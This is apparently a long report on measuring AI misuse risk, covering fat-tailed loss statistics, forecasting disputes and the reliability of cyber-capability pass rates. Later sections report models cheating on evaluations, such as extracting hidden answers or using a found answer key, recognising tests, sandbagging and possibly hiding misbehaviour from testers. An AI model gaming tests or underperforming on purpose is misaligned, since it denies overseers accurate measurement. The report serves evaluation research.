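In finance, the standard measures of these two kinds are value at risk and expected shortfall. Value at risk is the loss that a bank or investor has a small stated chance, such as 1%, of exceeding over some period. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases that exceed it. The two threats in the example both have a 1% value at risk of 100,000 deaths, but their expected shortfalls are 150,000 and 725,000.

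The value at risk of a combination of threats can also exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Suppose two independent threats each have a 0.9% chance per year of killing 100,000 people and otherwise kill nobody. Each has a 1% value at risk of zero, but together they have a 1.8% chance of killing at least 100,000 people, so their combined value at risk is 100,000. A regulator who allowed any threat with less than a 1% chance of such a disaster could approve both and end up with a total risk above that limit. Expected losses, by contrast, add up, and the expected shortfall of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls.

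Catastrophe insurers work with more than one point on the curve. According to *Risk caused by the propagation of earthquake losses through the economy*, the most common measures in insurance and disaster management are the average annual loss and the loss exceedance curve. Modellers calculate both from a large set of simulated events. If event $k$ happens $F_k$ times a year on average and causes a loss $L_k$, then

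$$AAL = \sum_k E(L_k)\,F_k, \qquad \nu(l) = \sum_k \Pr(L_k > l)\,F_k$$

Here $\nu(l)$ is the average number of events per year that cause a loss greater than $l$. When such events are rare, $\nu(l)$ is close to the probability of at least one in a year. The area under $\nu$ is the average annual loss.

Suppose a model has three earthquakes: one causing a $10 million loss every 10 years on average, one causing a $200 million loss every 100 years, and one causing a $5 billion loss every 1,000 years. They contribute $1 million, $2 million and $5 million to an average annual loss of $8 million. Losses above $100 million happen about once in 91 years.

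Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) state in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that insurers never hedge with exceedance probabilities and use expected shortfall instead. This is a fair criticism of relying on one exceedance probability, but not of using the full exceedance curve, from which an insurer can calculate expected shortfall at any level.

*Pandemic risk* also built an exceedance function for influenza, using six pandemics since the 1700s, which killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, or 2 to 6 million people at the population of 2017. For more severe pandemics, it had to fit a curve to the output of other models. One of these, made for the insurance industry, estimated the chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1% a year. *Global health 2050* describes later work in which Madhav and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of possible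 respiratory pandemics, including how they start and spread. In each case, the curve for the most severe outcomes depends more on the model than on the historical record.

### Tail indices in historical data

Historical data can suggest what tail index to assume, but studies report it in different ways. Some give $a$ itself, some give its inverse $\xi$, and some give the exponent of the probability density, which is $a + 1$. A reported value of 2.4 therefore means an index of 1.4 if it is the density exponent.

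*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) analyses 72 outbreaks since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail to the outbreaks with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the total, and estimated $\xi$ at 1.62, an index of about 0.6. An index of 1 or below means that the area under the curve, and therefore the average, is infinite. But the standard error was 0.52, so an approximate 95% interval for the index runs from 0.4 to 1.7 and includes values with a finite average. When they randomly changed each death toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, $\xi$ stayed above 1. This check addresses imprecise death tolls, but the estimate still depends on a small number of extreme epidemics.

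Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same outbreaks. His power-law fit gave an even lower index of 0.34, but a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted at least as well. Data he simulated from the lognormal were indistinguishable from the real data on Cirillo and Taleb's tests. He also doubted that the list was complete, because it has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Restricting the data to 1485–2000, which excludes the Black Death, gave a similar index of 0.33, so that single event does not explain the low estimate.

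Corral is right that the data can't establish a power law, but his fitted lognormal still implies an average of about 26 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the data. More than half of that comes from death tolls larger than the world's population. Capping tolls at 8 billion lowers the average to about 14 million. The ratio $G_K/(K\,S(K))$ tends to 1 for a lognormal as the threshold rises, but at 100,000 deaths this one gives a ratio of about 300, even with the cap. For a decision, whether the average is finite matters less than how much of it comes from death tolls larger than any yet observed.

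For terrorism, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* found that one power law could describe both small and large attacks since 1968. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) gives a density exponent of 2.4 ± 0.2 for attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the tail index is about 1.4. The expected loss from attacks above a threshold would then be 3.5 times the product of the threshold and the probability of exceeding it, with a range from 2.7 to 6. However, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) could not rule out a lognormal or a stretched exponential, both of which have thinner tails than a power law, and recommended using several models of the tail.

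Financial losses from cyber incidents have a tail about as fat as that of epidemic deaths. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses across eight lines of business. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found indices below 1 in losses from 2008 to 2020, and warned that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

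In the database used by *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), the average loss was about 160 times the median. Five percent of losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. These shares imply a power-law index of about 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million, and about 0.92 between $100 million and $1 billion. Because the index rises with loss size, whereas a true power law would keep it constant, an index estimated from mid-sized losses could overstate the chance of the largest ones.

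None of these datasets includes attacks aided by a capable AI model. Most of the epidemics on the list were natural, and deliberate ones could follow a different distribution. The historical indices work better as a range of assumptions to try than as estimates for AI misuse.

### When only a cap keeps the average finite

An epidemic cannot kill more people than exist, so an infinite average must come from extending a fitted curve past what is possible. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the data to make the world's population, then 7.7 billion, the upper limit. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. They call the higher figure the shadow mean because it includes disasters that are possible but have not happened.

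When the index is low, the result depends heavily on the cap. The table is for the earlier threat, which has a 1% chance per year of causing at least 100,000 deaths. Losses above the cap count as equal to the cap.

| Tail index | Expected deaths per year, no cap | Cap of 8 billion | Cap of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1.16 | 7,250 | 6,200 | 5,800 |
| 0.62 | infinite | 190,000 | 86,000 |

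Lowering the cap from 8 billion to 1 billion more than halves expected deaths when the index is 0.62, but makes no visible difference when the index is 3. The threats in the top and bottom rows have the same exceedance probability, but their expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 100 under the higher cap.

When the index is exactly 1, the borderline case, every tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the area. If the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths is 1%, the ranges from 100,000 to 1 million and from 1 million to 10 million each add 2,300 expected deaths a year. *Assessing Risk Acceptability and Tolerability in Italian Tunnels* uses a curve of this shape for accidents and cuts it off at a maximum number of deaths to keep the expected number finite.

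Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo calculate that with an index of about 1.13, an average would need $10^{14}$ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. In the review *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo repeats their rule of thumb that variables with an index of 2.5 or less are unpredictable in practice. By that standard, nobody could estimate the average harm from epidemics, terrorism or cyberattacks by averaging past losses. An estimate has to come from a model of the tail, with the cap and the index stated as assumptions.

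### The dispute over forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for questions such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, and the organisers score them on what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research programme won a series of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community and identified unusually accurate participants, known as superforecasters. In 2020, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called this work a "masquerade". They argued that probabilities are bounded between 0 and 1 while losses are not, so a small error in a tail probability can accompany a very large error in losses. They wanted risk managers to use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the tail directly, and to take precautions against systemic risks without waiting for more evidence.

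Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that they had never tried to estimate tails. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts give better probabilities on questions that would soon have an answer, and the organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, competing research teams and a prediction market of analysts with classified information.

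They also argued that precaution requires probabilities. Someone has to decide which stories about systemic risk are too implausible to act on, or anyone with a frightening story could veto a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Better forecasters could catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. In hypothetical curves that Tetlock and colleagues drew from earlier results, superforecasters who caught half of all real threats would raise false alarms on 16% of the threats that weren't real, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Policymakers would then decide how many false alarms to accept.

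In their 2023 reply, Taleb, Richman and colleagues maintained that skill at predicting the chance of passing a threshold "provides no information" on the expected loss beyond it. They added that under a power law, the loss level that corresponds to a probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{-1/a}$, so uncertainty about $p$ leads to larger uncertainty about the loss when $a$ is low. If $p$ is wrong by a factor of 2, the loss level is wrong by a factor of 1.3 when $a$ is 3, and 3.1 when $a$ is 0.62. If values of $p$ near zero are likely enough, the average corresponding loss is infinite.

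The claim of no information goes too far. Expected loss above a fixed threshold is the chance of passing it multiplied by the average loss once passed:

$$G_K = S(K) \times E[X \mid X > K]$$

If forecasters overstate $S(K)$ by a factor of 2, they overstate the expected loss by a factor of 2, whatever the tail index, so correcting that error is useful. The infinite error in the reply arises in a different calculation, which finds the loss that corresponds to a given probability.

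Taleb makes the stronger case that errors in estimating the size of a loss are likely to be larger than errors in estimating its probability. Among events that kill more than 100,000 people, the average death toll is 150,000 if the tail index is 3, and 19 million if the index is 0.62 and deaths are capped at 8 billion. Few forecasters' probabilities would be wrong by a factor that large unless the event was extremely rare. Tetlock and colleagues don't claim to have evidence for such events. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly.

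Each side also chose an example that suited its view of how useful forecasts are. Tetlock and colleagues asked what an American president would have done in 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had gone from 1% to 10%. Taleb and his co-authors asked who would act differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%. A tenfold revision can change a decision, but a revision of two percentage points usually won't. The two sides also disagree about a paper that Taleb and Tetlock wrote together in 2013. Tetlock and colleagues cite it as recognising that the approaches are complementary, while Taleb and his co-authors read it as concluding the opposite.

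### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Taleb acknowledges in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* that people can become quite good at yes-or-no forecasts, at least over short periods with quick feedback, and that the worst possible mistake is bounded. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one question is between 0 and 1, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

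Even with a bounded score, it can take a long time to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 1%. The first forecaster's expected score is lower, and therefore better, by only 0.0001. Distinguishing the two with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) would take about 3,100 independent questions, or about 3,100 years if the only question is whether a disaster happens in a given year.

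Forecasts of the size of losses are harder to score than forecasts of whether losses will exceed a threshold. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule gives the correct forecast, and only that forecast, the best expected score. The average is elicitable, using squared error. But if losses follow a power law with an index of 2 or below, the expected squared error is infinite. The infinite part cancels when two forecasters' scores are compared, but a few enormous losses can still determine which forecaster scores better.

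Expected shortfall is not elicitable by itself. To score it, the judge must know which losses count as extreme, which depends on another forecast, value at risk. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the two can be scored as a pair under mild conditions. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) concluded that expected shortfall is among the most satisfactory risk measures, but that forecasts of it can be compared only jointly with value at risk. With a fixed threshold, such as 100,000 deaths, judges could score forecasts of the average loss on events above it without a value at risk forecast. But if such events had a 1% chance per year, judges would wait about a century for each data point.

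The shape of the tail is even harder to assess with a score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no score can elicit the tail index, even together with any fixed number of other well-behaved quantities. Asking forecasters for a whole probability distribution doesn't help. Mixing a fat-tailed distribution into a thin-tailed one gives the mixture a fat tail, however small the weight on the fat-tailed part. But as that weight shrinks towards zero, the mixture's expected score approaches that of the thin-tailed distribution, so the difference can be too small to detect.

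A small chance of a fatter tail can more than double expected loss without changing the exceedance probability. The threat described earlier, with a 1% annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths and a tail index of 3, has an expected loss of 1,500 deaths a year. If each such event had a 1% chance of coming instead from a tail with an index of 0.62, capped at 8 billion deaths, the expected loss would rise to about 3,400 deaths a year, while the exceedance probability would stay at 1%. An event from the fatter tail would happen about once in 10,000 years, so we could not tell from any realistic record of forecasts whether the extra 1,900 deaths a year belonged in the estimate.

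*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how people tend to evaluate forecasts only after an extreme event, which makes it worthwhile to always predict disaster. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year. In a year when it happens, a forecaster who always says 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01, and one who correctly says 1% gets 0.98, where lower is better. Over all years, the first forecaster's expected score is 0.80 and the second's is 0.01. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged only after disasters have an incentive to exaggerate.

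A forecaster can be calibrated across all outcomes, so that events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and still be unreliable about extremes, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) developed separate checks for extreme outcomes and tried them on forecasts of European rainfall. Rainfall forecasters have many heavy storms to learn from, but there is no comparable series of AI-enabled catastrophes.

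### Which measure suits which decision

An exceedance probability is a better guide than expected loss when the consequences change sharply at a known level. Taleb praises the Dutch for building dykes to withstand extreme sea levels instead of average ones. A dyke builder needs to choose a height that the sea is very unlikely to exceed. The same is true for an insurer that would go bankrupt above a certain loss, or a health system that would run out of beds above a certain number of patients.

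The probability of exceeding a given loss can also be enough to compare the same threat with and without an AI model. If the model makes successful attacks 50% more frequent but doesn't change the distribution of harm per attack, the chance of a rare disaster and the expected loss both rise by about 50%, whatever the tail index. This stops being true if the model also makes attacks more damaging.

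A proportional increase doesn't show how many deaths are at stake, so expected loss is the better measure for deciding how much to spend on safeguards or which threats to deal with first. Halving the frequency of the threat with an index of 3 would save 750 lives a year, while halving that of the threat with an index of 1.16 would save 3,625. If both reductions cost the same, the exceedance probabilities would give no reason to prefer the second. When the index may be close to or below 1, nobody knows enough to justify a single figure for expected loss, so an analyst should report how it changes with the index and the cap.

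Expected loss also treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths. A government might reasonably consider the 1% chance worse, especially if society could not recover from a million deaths. For such risks, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo want evidence that an activity is harmless before it goes ahead, which leaves open how unlikely a disaster must be before a government may ignore it. Regulators in other industries often make that judgement explicit by setting limits at several levels of loss. A government could, for example, accept a 1% chance per year of 100,000 deaths but only a 0.01% chance per year of 1 million. The threat with an index of 3 would meet both limits, but the threat with an index of 1.16 would fail the second.

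## How accurately pass rates measure capability

Estimating the expected harm from AI misuse, or the chance that harm exceeds some level, requires the probability that an attempt succeeds. Testers estimate that probability from a pass rate. With few attempts or few tasks, luck can change the pass rate a great deal. Test conditions can also bias it upward or downward, and repeating the test under the same conditions doesn't remove that bias.

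### Sampling error on a simulated network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of each success rate, so the apparent doubling is uncertain.

An exact 95% confidence interval contains the success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ satisfy

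$$P(X \ge 3 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 3 \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in 10 independent attempts. A model that succeeds 6.7% of the time would get three or more successes in only 2.5% of such tests, and a model that succeeds 65% of the time would get three or fewer in only 2.5% of them.

| Model | Attempts that completed the attack | 95% interval for the success rate |
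|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Expected harm is proportional to the chance of success, so sampling error alone would make an estimate based on the April result uncertain by a factor of nearly 10.

The intervals for April and May overlap from 26% to 65%. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would have happened about 37% of the time, so the two results are weak evidence of improvement. AISI has better evidence from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

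Two models can differ in capability even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and the May checkpoint overlap slightly, but if the two were equally capable, a difference as large as 0 passes against 6 would occur only about 1% of the time. Smaller differences take many more attempts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true pass rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 attempts with each model, and each attempt on this network can use 100 million tokens.

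A score also depends on which tasks the testers chose. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. These percentages match 75 and 72 successes in 105 attempts, which would fit 21 tasks tried five times each. If all 105 attempts were independent, the margin of error on each score would be about 9 percentage points. If a model solved each task either every time or never, repeated attempts would add no information and the margin would be about 20 points. In April, AISI had given Mythos Preview 73%, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

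Few benchmark developers report this kind of uncertainty. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a review of benchmarks in which only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

### What a finish-or-fail score hides

A test that counts only completed attacks gives Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of the 32 steps, the same 0% as a model that can't complete any. The score doesn't show that someone who could get Claude Opus 4.6 past the point where it stalled might finish the attack.

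The average number of steps completed also helps to interpret the Mythos Preview result. Its ten April attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, slightly more than the average for all attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. But the steps differ in difficulty, and an attack that stops halfway doesn't necessarily do half the damage.

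Neither score shows why a model failed. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, results on the simulated networks also don't show whether a model lacks cyber skill or can't keep planning over a long attack. A person working with the model might be able to supply the planning.

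Some newer tests record partial progress more carefully. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, gives models goals on real systems with their normal defences. Graders give credit for finding a genuine flaw or reaching a useful midpoint (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026).

### What the simulated networks leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the attack begins after the attacker has gained access. So a pass rate on them probably overstates how often the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

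AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The 95% intervals for these pass rates are 74% to 100% and 72% to 100%, respectively.

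The test conditions are now a bigger problem for these results than sampling error, and they limit what the 100% success rate implies about real networks. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The network's computers had automated protection, but nobody responded to alerts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI plans to fix the access error and to test models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

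A pass rate measures how a model performs on a particular test, so a model can score high on a weakly defended network and zero on a better defended one. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although in July it nearly completed the full attack on the earlier 32-step network, the best result of any model in AISI's comparison.

### Test conditions that lower the score

A score is too low when testers don't elicit a model's full capability, as Project Naptime showed for GPT-4 Turbo. AISI uses a simple scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps) and says stronger scaffolds would raise scores. It expects that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results on Zero Energy. Weak elicitation can also distort comparisons between models. In its July tests, AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the task, so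 it may have slightly underestimated them.

Limits on computing power also lower scores. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of short cyber tasks, and acknowledges that this limit understates what recent models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy, so a limit of 2.5 million would have stopped it after about 3% of those tokens. That run cost $168, which many attackers could afford.

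*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that scores at a fixed budget can misrank models. AISI found that recent models benefit more than older ones from larger budgets, so a small budget can hide part of the difference between them. Limiting the number of attempts has a similar effect if a real attacker could keep trying.

Safeguards lower the score too if testers leave them on, because a refusal counts as a failure. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards of the models it tested on Zero Energy, and warns that the results don't reflect the models' performance with safeguards on. This is the right choice for measuring capability, because the formula for expected harm has a separate factor, $u$, for the share of attempts that get past safeguards. Using a score from a test with safeguards on would count that factor twice. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of the attempts it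 helps with, and its safeguards stop 90% of attempts, so $u$ is 10%. The true success rate is 6%, which would also be the pass rate in a test with safeguards on. An analyst who took 6% as the capability and multiplied it by $u$ would get 0.6%, a tenth of the correct figure.

### Leaked, faulty and saturated tests

Leaked test items usually make a score too high. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in some code. If the task was in the training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory. Suppose a model can solve 20% of new tasks and has memorised the answers to 30% of the tasks on a test. It would score 44% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2).

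Keeping the task out of the training data doesn't help if the model can look up the flaw online. Turning off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet. AISI turned it off for Zero Energy. FrontierCyber avoids planted flaws, but a secret flaw can soon become public. Irregular therefore ties each evaluation to a dated set of challenges and software versions.

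Faulty test items can make a score too low, as when a grader rejects correct answers, or too high, as when a model can answer a multiple-choice question by using a shortcut. If faulty graders reject every answer to 10% of the tasks, even a model that can do every task will score no more than 90%.

A saturated test, on which models score close to the maximum, sets only a lower bound on their ability. *One Capability or Many?* cites a study that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated, older ones more often. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's short suite, each at least eight hours long, on every attempt. Even if those six were a random sample of all tasks that long, the result would be compatible with a model that could solve as few as 54% of them, or with one that could solve far harder tasks.

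AISI limits tokens partly because of saturation. Without the limit, success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate how long a task the models can complete. The limit allows comparisons over time, but it also makes the scores understate what the models can do.

### How the scoring of cheating changed one result 24-fold

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

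METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored its cheating attempts.

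| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success makes the estimate too high if real work doesn't offer the same shortcuts. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

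It is less clear how to treat cheating on a cyber test, because finding an unintended way in may be the skill testers want to measure. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A shortcut that exists only in the test environment is weak evidence of ability against real targets, but one that relies on an ordinary configuration mistake may work elsewhere. The pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so someone has to read the records of individual attempts.

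METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own measurements and on the assumption that progress had not suddenly accelerated.

### Models that recognize tests or underperform on purpose

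A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how often models recognize tests. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of this recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of the cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 put the recognition into words in about 9% of transcripts, so searching a model's written output may miss many cases.

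These figures measure whether models recognise that they are being tested. Recognising a test may not change a model's score, but it can raise or lower it, depending on how the model responds. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it, which raises the score. A model that behaves more cautiously in tests would appear safer than it is. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that covert misbehaviour rose when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning. This is strong evidence that awareness of a test affects behaviour, but it does not show that models hide dangerous skills.

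More testing of the same kind doesn't reveal whether a model behaves differently when a setting looks like a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always succeeds when the setting looks like a test and never succeeds otherwise, while the other succeeds half the time in both settings. If a test draws equally on both settings and reports only the average, both models score 50%. To tell them apart, testers must report results for each setting separately. In another example, a model misbehaves in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher in ordinary use, it is 25%, above the limit.

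If a model detected that it was being tested, a genuine success still proves that it has a dangerous capability, but its pass rate may differ from its success rate in real use.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, makes capability scores too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers have observed it in experiments. Unlike bad luck, it doesn't average out over repeated attempts. If a model could do a dangerous task but deliberately failed every time, 1,000 attempts would produce a very narrow confidence interval near zero.

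METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour and would probably have noticed something more serious. But METR warned that less visible misbehaviour in future models could be a worse sign, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. A model that isn't caught misbehaving in tests could therefore be either safer or better at hiding its misbehaviour, and METR says that distinguishing the two requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

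### From success rates to capability levels

Developers usually need to turn a set of scores into a single level that they can compare with a capability threshold. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes that testers group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times, and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a cut-off that testers choose in advance, such as 10%.

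The choice of cut-off can change which model ranks higher, as in this example with invented success rates.

| | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 85% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| Model B | 60% | 45% | 30% | 20% | 2% |

With a cut-off of 10% and straight lines between the points, model A has a capability level of 4.2 and model B has 4.6. With a cut-off of 50%, model A has 2.8 and model B has 1.7. Model A also has the higher overall pass rate, 47% against 31%. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information, but says decision-makers often need one.

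A time horizon is the same kind of measure, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes a human. METR mainly uses a cut-off of 50% success, and AISI's cyber analysis uses 80%. A low cut-off suits a threat in which an attacker can easily retry and needs only one success, while a high one suits a long attack in which any failure ends the attempt.

Sampling error also affects the capability level. If testers made 50 attempts at difficulty 4, model A's 12% would be six successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 24%. Its true success rate at that difficulty could easily be below the cut-off, which would put its level below 4.

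The difficulty ratings may also be wrong. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Nobody knows in advance how hard it is to break into the real systems in FrontierCyber, so Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the number of steps and the strength of the defences, then checks the prediction against the results. If testers overestimate the difficulty of the tasks that a model solves, they will overestimate the model's capability level.

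To connect capability levels to a threat, Irregular lists the combinations of skills that would make the threat possible, with a minimum level for each skill. A model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums in any one combination. This is more informative than a single pass mark because a model that excels at one skill may lack another that the attack requires. But the result is only a yes or no, so estimating expected harm would still require the success rates.

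### The gap between tests and real use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. They give three reasons. Many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they claim to, good benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might fail.

Some of the evidence comes from ordinary uses of AI. In one study, training models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. These cases show that tests can miss important failures, but not whether dangerous-capability tests overstate or understate what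 an attacker could do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that tests can do either, depending on how the test environment differs from the real one.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several ways to check whether a test measures what it should. One is to check its content validity, or whether it covers the whole ability and not only the parts that are easy to measure. AISI's simulated networks lack full content validity because they leave out how an attacker gains access and how defenders respond. In a review cited by *One Capability or Many?*, only 53.4% of benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured the intended ability.

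Another check is whether different tests of the same ability agree. In AISI's July comparison, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but performed only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the 32-step network attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks and fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the network attack. The two kinds of test roughly agreed that the open models lagged the best closed ones by four to seven months, but not on which closed model each was equivalent to. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer scenarios. The long attack may also require planning that the short tasks don't measure.

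The most direct check is whether scores correlate with an outcome outside the test, which is called criterion validity. For cyber capability, that outcome would be success against real organisations, and testers can't stage such attacks without permission. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore had to rely on judgement when it interpreted the Zero Energy result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He did not say how large a share, and it can't be calculated from the 100% pass rate. In biology, researchers can get closer to a real outcome by measuring whether people complete harmless laboratory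 tasks more often with a model's help.

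## Randomized trials of whether models help people

A knowledge test measures only what a model can answer. An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only other tools, so it estimates $p - p_0$ directly, though for a harmless task. The largest uplift trial in a biology laboratory included a model that had already outscored most expert virologists on a written test. Participants who could use that model completed the main sequence of tasks slightly less often than those who had only the internet.

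### What the Virology Capabilities Test compares

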